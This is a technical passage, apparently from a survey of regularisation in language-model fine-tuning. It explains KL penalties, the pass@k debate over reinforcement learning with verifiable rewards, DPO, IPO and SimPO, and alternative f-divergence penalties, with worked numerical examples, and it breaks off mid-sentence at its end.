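Research on simulated robots had already shown that training can fail even when the reference policy has full support. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained policies for walking and for manipulating objects with a robot hand, using a reference policy fitted to expert demonstrations. An action in these tasks is a list of real numbers, and the reference is usually a Gaussian whose mean μ₀ and variance σ₀² depend on the state.

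A Gaussian has full support however small its variance is. For a policy with mean μ and variance σ², the penalty in one dimension is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

Suppose the policy has variance 0.01 and its mean lies 0.5 away from the reference's. The KL divergence is 12.5 nats if the reference's variance is also 0.01, and 128 nats if it is 0.001. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient also grows without limit as the reference's variance shrinks, because it contains the term (a − μ₀)/σ₀², where a is an action and μ₀ and σ₀² are the reference's mean and variance.

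Such small variances arise in practice. The fitted neural networks predicted the smallest variances in situations far from the demonstrations, where the variances should have been largest. To isolate the effect, the researchers fixed a reference mean that achieved 60% of the best performance and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, and the policies received less reward or stopped learning. Values below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

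Setting a minimum variance for the reference policy keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards poor actions. The neural-network references in their experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, and this did not solve the problem. Using a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from its data, led to nearly 100% success on a door-opening task, whereas references with the same mean and neural-network estimates of the variance reached at most 20%.

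In a language model, the penalty rises more gradually as the reference probability falls. A token with reference probability 10⁻⁶ contributes a log ratio of at most 13.8 nats, and lowering that probability to 10⁻¹² only doubles the maximum to 27.6. The point about floors still applies, because a tiny positive probability makes the penalty finite but leaves the answer too unlikely to be sampled in practice.

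### The pass@k dispute

Does reinforcement learning ever produce correct answers that the base model, meaning the model before this training, practically never gives? Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability p, then

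pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k = 256 answers is correct is 0.92 for p = 0.01, but only 0.025 for p = 0.0001. A large k therefore tests for rare abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with their GRPO-trained versions in mathematics, and they ran similar comparisons in coding and visual reasoning. All models sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model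 solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard grade-school problems, and found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, and concluded that training introduces no new reasoning. The probability evidence is thin, since it covers 16 answers to each of two competition problems. By contrast, a distilled model, which learns from a stronger model's written solutions, scored above its base model at every k.

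With rewards of 0 and 1, the closed-form solution multiplies the reference policy's probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is never below 1. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k therefore cannot fall for any k. The observed losses in pass@k must arise because training does not reach the optimum, or because the test questions lie outside the training set, where the objective does not constrain the policy. A weak KL penalty does not prevent these losses. When Yue and colleagues added a KL term with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 dropped sharply.

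*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the decline to polarisation, in which success becomes nearly certain on some questions and failure nearly certain on others. Suppose the model has a 0.1 probability of answering each of two questions correctly on a single attempt, and training moves one probability to 1 and the other to 0. Average pass@1 rises from 0.1 to 0.5, while average pass@100 falls from almost 1 to 0.5.

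Wu and colleagues counted the questions that models gained or lost the ability to solve after reinforcement learning, sampling between 1,024 and 8,192 answers per question in their main comparisons. They tested ProRL, a series of small models trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, whose developers argue that such training expands what a model can solve. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and its base both solved 2,388. Only the trained model solved another 48, and only the base solved another 175. Losses exceeded gains for every model they tested, though narrowly for the larger ones. One 14-billion-parameter model lost 23 questions and gained 8.

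Many of the gains at k = 1 were on problems the base model could already solve with enough attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time on a single attempt and its base model 12%, but both solved every problem with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, though, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

The crossings may be partly noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires evidence of both a gain at small k and a loss at large k. Only one of nine public models met it at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, and none did after a correction for multiple tests. Three of the four models taken from Yue and colleagues' study failed outright. The tests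 had little power, so these results do not refute the crossings. At one setting, a test with 1,000 questions would have detected a loss of the size estimated for ProRL only 21% of the time.

The token limit mattered a great deal. Base models tend to write longer answers, which are marked wrong if a tight limit cuts them off. For one model, Yang found no crossing at 8,000 tokens and a statistically supported one at 32,000. On 1,060 fresh competition problems at the higher limit, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base somewhere between k = 11 and k = 63, while two with 7 billion showed no statistically supported loss.

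In both smaller models, the loss came from 33 problems, about 3% of the set, that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. The crossing disappears when these problems are removed, but this is partly by construction, since Yang selected them because the trained model failed them. The persistence of such failures is more informative. Of 22 problems that an earlier ProRL test had identified in the same way, 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts, including 2,048 without top-p truncation. The trained models mostly wrote complete solutions to such problems and often repeated the same wrong answer.

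ProRL training also had very different effects on problems of equal initial difficulty. The base model solved each of two problems from the AIME, an American school competition, in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the counts were 105 and 0. Under the tilted distribution for rewards of 0 and 1, problems with the same initial success rate would also have the same final success rate, so ProRL is far from the standard optimum for that base model.

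One explanation for why rare successes gain so little is that GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, observe that if every answer in the group fails, all the differences are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. With a success probability of p = 0.001 and groups of eight, this happens more than 99% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without exploration from outside, ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base distribution already contains.

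Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling average does not show that a model has gained no new abilities. If one in eight of the model's answers to a problem is correct, pass@256 is already practically 1, so further updates on that problem cannot raise it but can still narrow the range of answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

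During this training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems that it had solved were no longer solved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base on difficult benchmarks. This is possible when the verifier gives −1 for a wrong answer and the algorithm does not subtract the group average, because failures then shift probability to other outputs. This result is the strongest evidence in the dispute that reinforcement learning can extend coverage without a teacher. It does not show that the base model could never have solved those problems, since 256 failures in a row are quite likely when the chance of success on each attempt is 0.001.

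Training on a teacher's solutions has a larger effect. Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem to find the edge of each model's ability. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that edge and then ran GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions first made useful reasoning more probable, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward. This fits the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which describes the outcome as dependent on how close a task is to the base model's existing competence.

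Yang ran the most controlled comparison, training five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and testing them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 answers each. The four GRPO versions solved fewer problems than the base model once k, the number of answers per problem, reached about 200. At k = 4,096 they solved 10 to 17 fewer, while the fifth version, fine-tuned on written solutions, solved 24 more. Cutting the KL coefficient tenfold made little difference. The GRPO deficits at k = 4,096 are consistent with zero, but the deficit that appeared near k = 200 was statistically clear for one version.

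*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why both camps can be right. The pass@k curves cross exactly when the losses reach into a finely spread range of very hard questions. Checking this requires knowing success probabilities close to zero, and n samples per question cannot distinguish probabilities well below 1/n. In Yang's example, the model will most likely fail all 256 attempts both on a question with success probability 0.001 and on one with success probability 0.00001. With 4,096 attempts, it solves the first at least once with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.04.

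## Direct preference optimisation: using the formula in reverse

The tilted distribution turns a reward into a policy. The proof of that result also solved the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method based on this equation. Every policy is the optimum for some reward, so a developer can fit that reward to people's comparisons by adjusting the policy itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains on a fixed dataset of answer pairs in which someone has marked the better answer.

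### How Z cancels

The equation contains Z, which nobody can compute for a real model. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the gap between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β · log Z is the same for both. Writing y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the gap is

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β · m, where m = log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))

The margin m measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer, relative to the reference. DPO puts this gap into the usual loss for a reward model:

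DPO loss = −log σ(β · m)

In the running example, A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and optimal probabilities 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211 at β = 1. The log ratios are −0.559 for A and 1.441 for C. Each equals the true reward minus log Z, so they differ by exactly 2, the true reward gap. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can be recovered this way, up to a constant for each prompt, if the reference gives every answer a positive probability. Among rewards that differ only by such a constant, exactly one has the form β · log(π/π_ref), so DPO can represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can.

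Partway through training, a policy assigns probabilities 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 to A, B and C, and a rater prefers C to A. The log ratios are log(0.55/0.70) = −0.241 for A and log(0.15/0.05) = 1.099 for C, so m = 1.340. At β = 1 the loss is −log σ(1.340) = 0.233, down from log 2 = 0.693 at the start, when the policy and reference were equal. If the rater had preferred A, the loss would be 1.572.

### What the reference contributes

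The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−β · m) · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)]

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The reference enters the gradient only through the weight σ(−β · m), which is 0.5 at the start of training. For the policy above, the weight is 0.21, and it would be 0.79 if the rater had preferred A. The reference therefore affects how soon a pair's push on the policy fades, but not the direction of the push. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weight, the model's text could degenerate.

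If many people compare the same two answers, the opposing updates cancel when σ(β · m) equals the share who prefer y_w. If 88% prefer C to A, this happens at m = 2/β, as the standard objective requires.

The ratio π/π_ref must be defined for both answers. In reinforcement learning, a policy restricted to the reference's support never produces an answer outside it, but a preference dataset can contain such answers. If the reference gives either answer in a pair zero probability, the margin is infinite or undefined. *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) extends DPO to fast image and protein generators whose probabilities must be estimated from samples, and its convergence proof explicitly requires both policies to be positive at both answers of almost every pair. An ordinary softmax model meets this condition, but a masked or truncated reference may not.

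Even when the reference model gives an answer positive probability, that probability can be a poor basis for comparison if the preference pairs came from a very different model. For a dialogue dataset with no suitable SFT model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a pretrained model on the preferred answers alone and used the result as the reference.

Their experiments also compared how well DPO and PPO optimise the shared objective. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's reward. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and several later studies found that DPO performed worse than training with a separate reward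 model.

### How split preferences become lopsided policies

Bradley-Terry rewards are measured in log odds among raters, so β has a definite meaning here. If a share p of people prefer y_1 to y_2, the optimal policy satisfies

π*(y_1) / π*(y_2) = [π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2)] · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

When the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, the optimised policy at β = 1 chooses between them in the same proportions as the raters. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, its odds are the raters' odds raised to the tenth power. A 60/40 split among raters has odds of 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, so the policy gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

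| Raters preferring y_1 | Policy's share for y_1 at β = 1 | at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. Even a reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would lead to a policy that almost completely ignores a large minority. That may be desirable on factual questions, but Xiao and colleagues are concerned with prompts that have no single correct answer, such as which dish a restaurant should add to its menu.

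They show that a lopsided reference has a similar effect even at β = 1. If the reference odds are 9 to 1 against the answer that 60% of people prefer, the optimal policy gives that answer only 14% of the time. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference very often gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in answer length are the cause, since each extra token makes an answer less likely. However, the measurement is a poor guide to the model's opinions, because a model can express one opinion in many wordings, and the odds between two particular wordings are weak evidence of the total probability of each opinion.

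As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus whose coefficient is 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)), does not depend on the reference policy, and matches the raters' proportions exactly. In the example, its probabilities are (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). They also prove that no other penalty of this general type has this property, apart from those that differ only by terms that do not affect the optimum.

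The pure entropy bonus produced unreadable text when applied to a real model. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, rose to about 2,300 for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and without the reference only the reward model penalises them. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the KL penalty for outputs that are unlikely under the reference and used the entropy bonus for the rest. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 nats. The answers also became more than twice as long. The test measured agreement with a reward model, so it is not direct evidence that the policy represents people better. Xiao and colleagues left a DPO version for future work.

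### When one answer always wins

If everyone prefers y_1 to y_2, the optimal policy no longer depends on β. In that case p = 1, and only an infinite reward gap fits the data. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives y_2 zero probability for every positive β. The loss, −log σ(β · m), keeps falling as m grows and never reaches a minimum, so a large β only slows the policy's approach to zero probability for y_2.

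The recorded judgements on a pair are unanimous far more often than people in general are. If 80% of people prefer y_1, three raters will all choose it about half the time. Many datasets record only one judgement per pair, so every preference in them is unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO has the same optimum as fitting a reward model and then solving the standard objective, even if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences badly. The proof requires the Bradley-Terry loss to have a finite minimiser, which doesn't exist if the answers fall into two groups and one group wins every comparison between them. In practice, the two-stage method has some protection against this problem because developers regularise reward models and stop their training early, so the fitted gaps stay finite and β keeps its meaning in the second stage. DPO lacks this protection because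 it has no second stage.

### IPO: a finite target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' answer was to change what the policy maximises. Let p(y beats μ) be the probability that a rater prefers y to an answer drawn from a fixed distribution μ. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses this probability as the reward in the standard objective, so the optimal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y beats μ) / β) / Z

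The reward now lies between 0 and 1, so the reward gaps can't become infinite. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely under both μ and the reference policy, and y_1 is always preferred to y_2. Against an opponent drawn from μ, y_1 wins with probability 3/4, because half the time the opponent is also y_1 and a tie counts as half a win. The corresponding probability for y_2 is 1/4. The optimal policy gives y_1 a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO gives y_1 a probability of 1 in all three cases.

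To train on pairs without a reward model, write u(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Comparing two answers removes Z again, so the optimal policy satisfies

u(y) − u(y′) = [p(y beats μ) − p(y′ beats μ)] / β

for every pair. One could minimise the squared difference between the two sides, but nobody observes these win probabilities. The data contain only a label I for each pair, equal to 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise. The label can replace the difference in win probabilities because u enters additively and both answers come from μ. When the square is expanded, the average of (u(y) − u(y′)) · I and the average of (u(y) − u(y′)) · [p(y beats μ) − p(y′ beats μ)] both equal the average of (2 · p(y beats μ) − 1) · u(y). The two losses therefore differ only by a constant.

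Each recorded pair then counts twice, once in each order, and contributes (m − 1/β)² + m². Completing the square gives, up to a constant factor and an added constant,

IPO loss = (m − 1/(2β))²

IPO aims to raise the preferred answer's odds by a factor of exp(1/(2β)) relative to the reference, and no further. The partway policy has a margin of 1.340 at β = 1, where the target margin is 0.5, so IPO would move it back towards the reference, whereas DPO would still increase the margin. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives this as the reason that IPO keeps its regularisation on a finite dataset and DPO may not.

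Suppose the data contain three comparisons, in which C beat B, B beat A and C beat A. At any β, DPO's loss approaches zero as the policy approaches always answering C. IPO's minimiser changes with β, from (0.61, 0.30, 0.09) at β = 1 to (0.01, 0.15, 0.84) at β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small softmax policies on a dataset with this structure and a uniform reference, and saw the same contrast between DPO and IPO in all ten repetitions. Their experiments used three or four actions and no language models, so they establish the mechanism but not how much it matters in practice.

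*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach IPO's finite target, with zero loss, and still give the rejected answer more probability. This happens when the reference's log odds against the preferred answer exceed 1/(2β). In the example, the reference favours A over C by 2.64 nats, so a policy that fits "C beats A" perfectly still ranks A above C unless β is below about 0.19.

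### Answers that nobody compared

Both losses depend on the policy only through the ratio of its probabilities for the two answers in a pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that they therefore control the odds between the two answers but do not keep either answer's probability near its reference value.

Suppose raters compare only A and B, and 73% prefer B, which matches a reward gap of 1. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when B is 0.97 times as likely as A. Infinitely many policies satisfy this condition, and all have the same loss. They include the standard optimum, (0.400, 0.389, 0.211), as well as (0.482, 0.468, 0.050), which leaves C at its reference probability, and (0.010, 0.010, 0.980), which almost always produces C.

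Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO. They also prove that IPO's minimiser is unique if the compared answers come from a distribution with the same support as the reference and the policy stays within that support. This result assumes unlimited data, whereas a finite dataset can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Even among the covered answers, the loss determines all the relative probabilities only if the comparisons link the answers together. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never across the two pairs, the loss does not determine how the policy divides probability between the pairs.

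The standard objective would still have a unique optimum here, because its penalty covers every answer the policy can produce. The reward model's estimate of C's reward might be poor, but given that estimate, the KL term would determine C's probability. With DPO, C's probability depends instead on the network's structure, its starting weights and the optimiser.

This freedom allows training to lower the probability of an answer that people preferred. Suppose the only comparison is "C beats A" and the policy moves to (0.10, 0.86, 0.04). At β = 1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.164 because A's probability has fallen by a much larger factor than C's. But C is still less likely than under the reference, and B, which nobody judged, now has most of the probability. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which DPO wrongly extrapolates to answers outside the data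 and lowers the probability of preferred answers. It addresses this by changing the divergence.

### Varying β in practice

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with one pair of answers scored by GPT-4. They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's own and corrects the score for length. They also counted how often the policy gave a higher probability to the better answer in a held-out pair.

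| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: better answer likelier | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: better answer likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, untrained | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best β was five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for these models, but only slightly larger than values that damaged the models. The share of correctly ranked pairs kept rising even as the scores fell, so a model can get better at ranking the dataset's answers while writing worse ones itself. Smaller β also gave some tokens much more extreme probabilities, which Liu and colleagues think makes the model unstable.

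At β = 0.1, the rewards implied by the Mistral policy ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but the policy itself gave the preferred response a higher probability in only half. The formula allows this because DPO fits changes from the reference policy. If the reference favoured the rejected response, training can raise the odds of the preferred one without making it the more likely of the two.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the usual reference with stronger models. This helped DPO only if the stronger model resembled the model being trained, probably in its architecture or pretraining data.

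### Two jobs for one coefficient

β can affect the trained model even if most recorded preferences are unanimous and the optimum is infinitely far away at every β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, offers an explanation based on the loss gradient with respect to the margin m, which has size β · σ(−β · m). The β inside σ determines how quickly a pair's weight fades as the margin grows, while the β in front scales every update, much as a learning rate does. At the start of training, the gradient's size is β/2.

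Kruzhilov supposes that training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient falls below some small tolerance t. Solving β · σ(−β · m) = t gives the margin at that point:

m = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1), for β > 2t

When β is below 2t, the updates are too small for training to start. Above 2t, the final margin rises with β to a peak at β ≈ 4.6t and then declines. Lowering β can therefore leave the policy further from the reference or closer to it, depending on which side of the peak β starts.

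To test this, Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.0005, the policy hardly moved. The value of β at which the divergence peaks depends on the learning rate and the optimiser, and adaptive optimisers, which rescale their own steps, hide part of the effect. The results are therefore compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that low values of β can push a model too far.

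The DPO loss is also a poor way to compare runs, because it depends only on the product β · m. The same partway policy has a loss of 0.233 at β = 1 and 0.628 at β = 0.1. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. His proposed loss has the same minimiser as DPO for any positive β but removes the factor of β from the size of the updates, so a developer can set the learning rate independently of β.

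### Pairs on which the reference is wrong

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined pairs for which the reference gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Suppose the reference's log odds for the preferred answer are −3 and training has raised the policy's to −1. The margin is 2, so at β = 1 the pair's weight has dropped to 0.12, although the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to give the rejected answer. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. On UltraFeedback, the reference favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs, even when it had already been trained on preferences.

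Their method, HyPO, treats the reference's log odds as zero whenever they are negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the case above, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark of instruction following.

With this change, training also no longer optimises the standard objective. In the running example, 88% of people prefer C to A, but that objective's exact optimum at β = 1 still makes A almost twice as likely as C, because the reference strongly favoured A. By the reasoning behind HyPO this is an error, while on the Bayesian interpretation it is correct, because a strong prior should outweigh moderate evidence. With HyPO, the same preferences would make C about seven times as likely as A. HyPO's benchmark gains suggest that, for whole answers, the reference's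 odds are often not worth keeping as a prior, perhaps because they depend so heavily on length.

### The case for dropping the reference

SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the reference altogether. Its loss is

SimPO loss = −log σ(β · d − γ)

where d is the average log probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and γ is a margin that the preferred answer should exceed. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a total log probability of −120, and the rejected one has 60 tokens and −90. By total log probability, the rejected answer is ahead by 30 nats. Per token, the values are −1.2 and −1.5, so the preferred answer is ahead by 0.3. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the loss is 0.644.

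The main argument for SimPO's design is that a model generates text from its own probabilities, without using a reference model. DPO can reduce its loss on a pair while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, whereas SimPO's gradient stays large until the preferred answer has the higher average log-probability per token. Averaging over tokens also removes much of the penalty on long answers, and training no longer has to run or store the reference model.

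However, a loss without a reference contains nothing that keeps the policy near a model known to write well. Liu and colleagues prove that removing the reference from DPO, without SimPO's other changes, corresponds to maximising reward plus an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues got unreadable text when they optimised this type of objective by reinforcement learning. Methods without a reference avoid this outcome partly by starting from a fine-tuned model, and partly through substitutes such as SimPO's averaging or ORPO's extra term, which trains the model to imitate preferred answers.

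In Liu and colleagues' experiments, simply removing the reference policy did not beat DPO with a well-chosen β. The ORPO paper had reported that its reference-free method outperformed DPO, but DPO did better once Liu and colleagues tuned its β. Comparisons that leave β at 0.1 may therefore understate how much the reference policy helps.

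## Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence

A developer who finds the reverse KL unsuitable can keep the reference policy and measure the distance from it with a different divergence.

Many such measures have one form. Write t(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) for the factor by which a policy changes an answer's probability, choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average it under the reference:

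D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · f(t(y))

Statisticians call this an f-divergence. Choosing f(t) = t · log t gives the reverse KL, f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL, and f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability.

### One condition for every penalty

The objective is now expected reward minus β · D_f. The argument with a Lagrange multiplier carries over almost unchanged. Differentiating the penalty with respect to π(y) gives f′(t(y)), because the factor π_ref(y) cancels, so at the optimum

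r(y) − β · f′(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = λ

for every answer that the policy can produce. The constant λ is the same for all of them. An answer gets zero probability only if the left side is at most λ there, which means that even the first sliver of probability would earn more elsewhere. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derive this from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to constraints such as π(y) ≥ 0.

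If g is the inverse of f′, the optimum is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · g((r(y) − λ) / β)

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For the reverse KL, g is an exponential, so λ comes out as a common factor and becomes the familiar 1/Z. With other penalties λ stays inside g, and dividing by a constant afterwards gives the wrong policy.

If the reference has full support, a strictly convex f makes the optimum unique. Total variation, with f(t) = |t − 1|/2, is convex but not strictly convex, so it can have more than one optimum. In the running example, A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At β = 1, the policy (0, 0.25, 0.75) reaches the maximum score of 1.05. Moving its remaining probability from B to C raises the reward and the penalty by the same amount, so (0, 0, 1) and every policy between the two also score 1.05.

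### Exponential, linear and reciprocal tilts

For the chi-squared divergence f′(t) = t − 1, so the optimum tilts the reference linearly:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, 1 + (r(y) − λ) / β)

As long as no answer's probability reaches zero, λ is the reference's average reward, which is 0.35 in the example. At β = 1 the factors are 0.65, 1.65 and 2.65, and the policy is (0.455, 0.413, 0.133). Its expected reward exceeds the reference's by 0.3275, which is the variance of the reward under the reference divided by β. For the reverse KL, this relation holds only approximately, at large β.

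The forward KL has f′(t) = −1/t, which gives

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives this formula on the condition that λ exceeds the highest reward, since otherwise some probabilities would be negative. There is no simple expression for λ, but in the example at β = 1, a numerical search gives λ = 2.113 and the policy (0.33, 0.22, 0.44).

| Penalty | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
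|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (0.63, 0.29, 0.07) | (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) | (0.004, 0.084, 0.912) |
| Chi-squared | (0.64, 0.29, 0.07) | (0.455, 0.413, 0.133) | (0, 0.67, 0.33) |
| Forward KL | (0.63, 0.29, 0.08) | (0.33, 0.22, 0.44) | (0.09, 0.06, 0.85) |

The three penalties give nearly the same policy at β = 4, because the policy stays close to the reference and all three functions have the same curvature at t = 1. The policies differ more as β falls. Under chi-squared, the probability of A reaches zero once β drops to 0.35, and the probability of B reaches zero at 0.05, so a finite penalty can produce a policy that always answers C. Neither KL penalty ever gives zero probability to an answer that the reference can give.

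The forward KL protects answers that are likely under the reference less as β falls, even though it is often described as "mass-covering". *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which applies the formula to whole solution strategies, shows that all strategies except the best one together keep at most β times their total reference probability, divided by the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies. In the example at β = 0.1, that leaves at most 0.095 for A and B together. This remaining probability shrinks in proportion to β rather than exponentially.

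The difference is larger for rare answers. Suppose again that the reference gives C a probability of one in a million. At β = 1, the optimal probability of C is about 0.000005 under the reverse KL and 0.000003 under chi-squared, but 0.37 under the forward KL. The forward KL averages over the reference's own answers, so it depends little on what the policy does elsewhere. Even if the reference gives C zero probability, the forward KL stays finite and the optimal policy still gives C a probability of 0.37. The reference therefore no longer needs full support for the policy to reach a good answer, but it still needs full support for the optimum to be unique, since two excluded answers tied for the top reward could share that 0.37 in any way. However, nothing restrains the policy if C's high reward is a mistake.

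### Which penalties allow a DPO-style loss

DPO works because the reverse-KL optimum expresses the reward in terms of the policy, up to a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. For other f-divergences, β · f′(π/π_ref) gives the reward up to a constant in the same way, provided that every answer keeps positive probability. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds if the reference has full support, f′ is invertible and f′ is undefined at zero. Forward and reverse KL meet these conditions, as does the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. In their experiments, changing the divergence traded reward against the diversity of the text.

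Chi-squared fails the test because f′(0) is −1, which is finite. Once A has probability zero, lowering its reward further doesn't change the policy, so the reward can't be recovered from the policy. This is inconvenient because chi-squared is the divergence with the strongest theoretical support for protecting a policy from errors in its reward.

### Coverage, and why a KL penalty can be too weak

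That claim comes from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, in which Huang, Zhan and colleagues study a developer with a fixed set of comparisons between answers drawn from the reference. They measure how well the data cover a policy π with a coverage coefficient:

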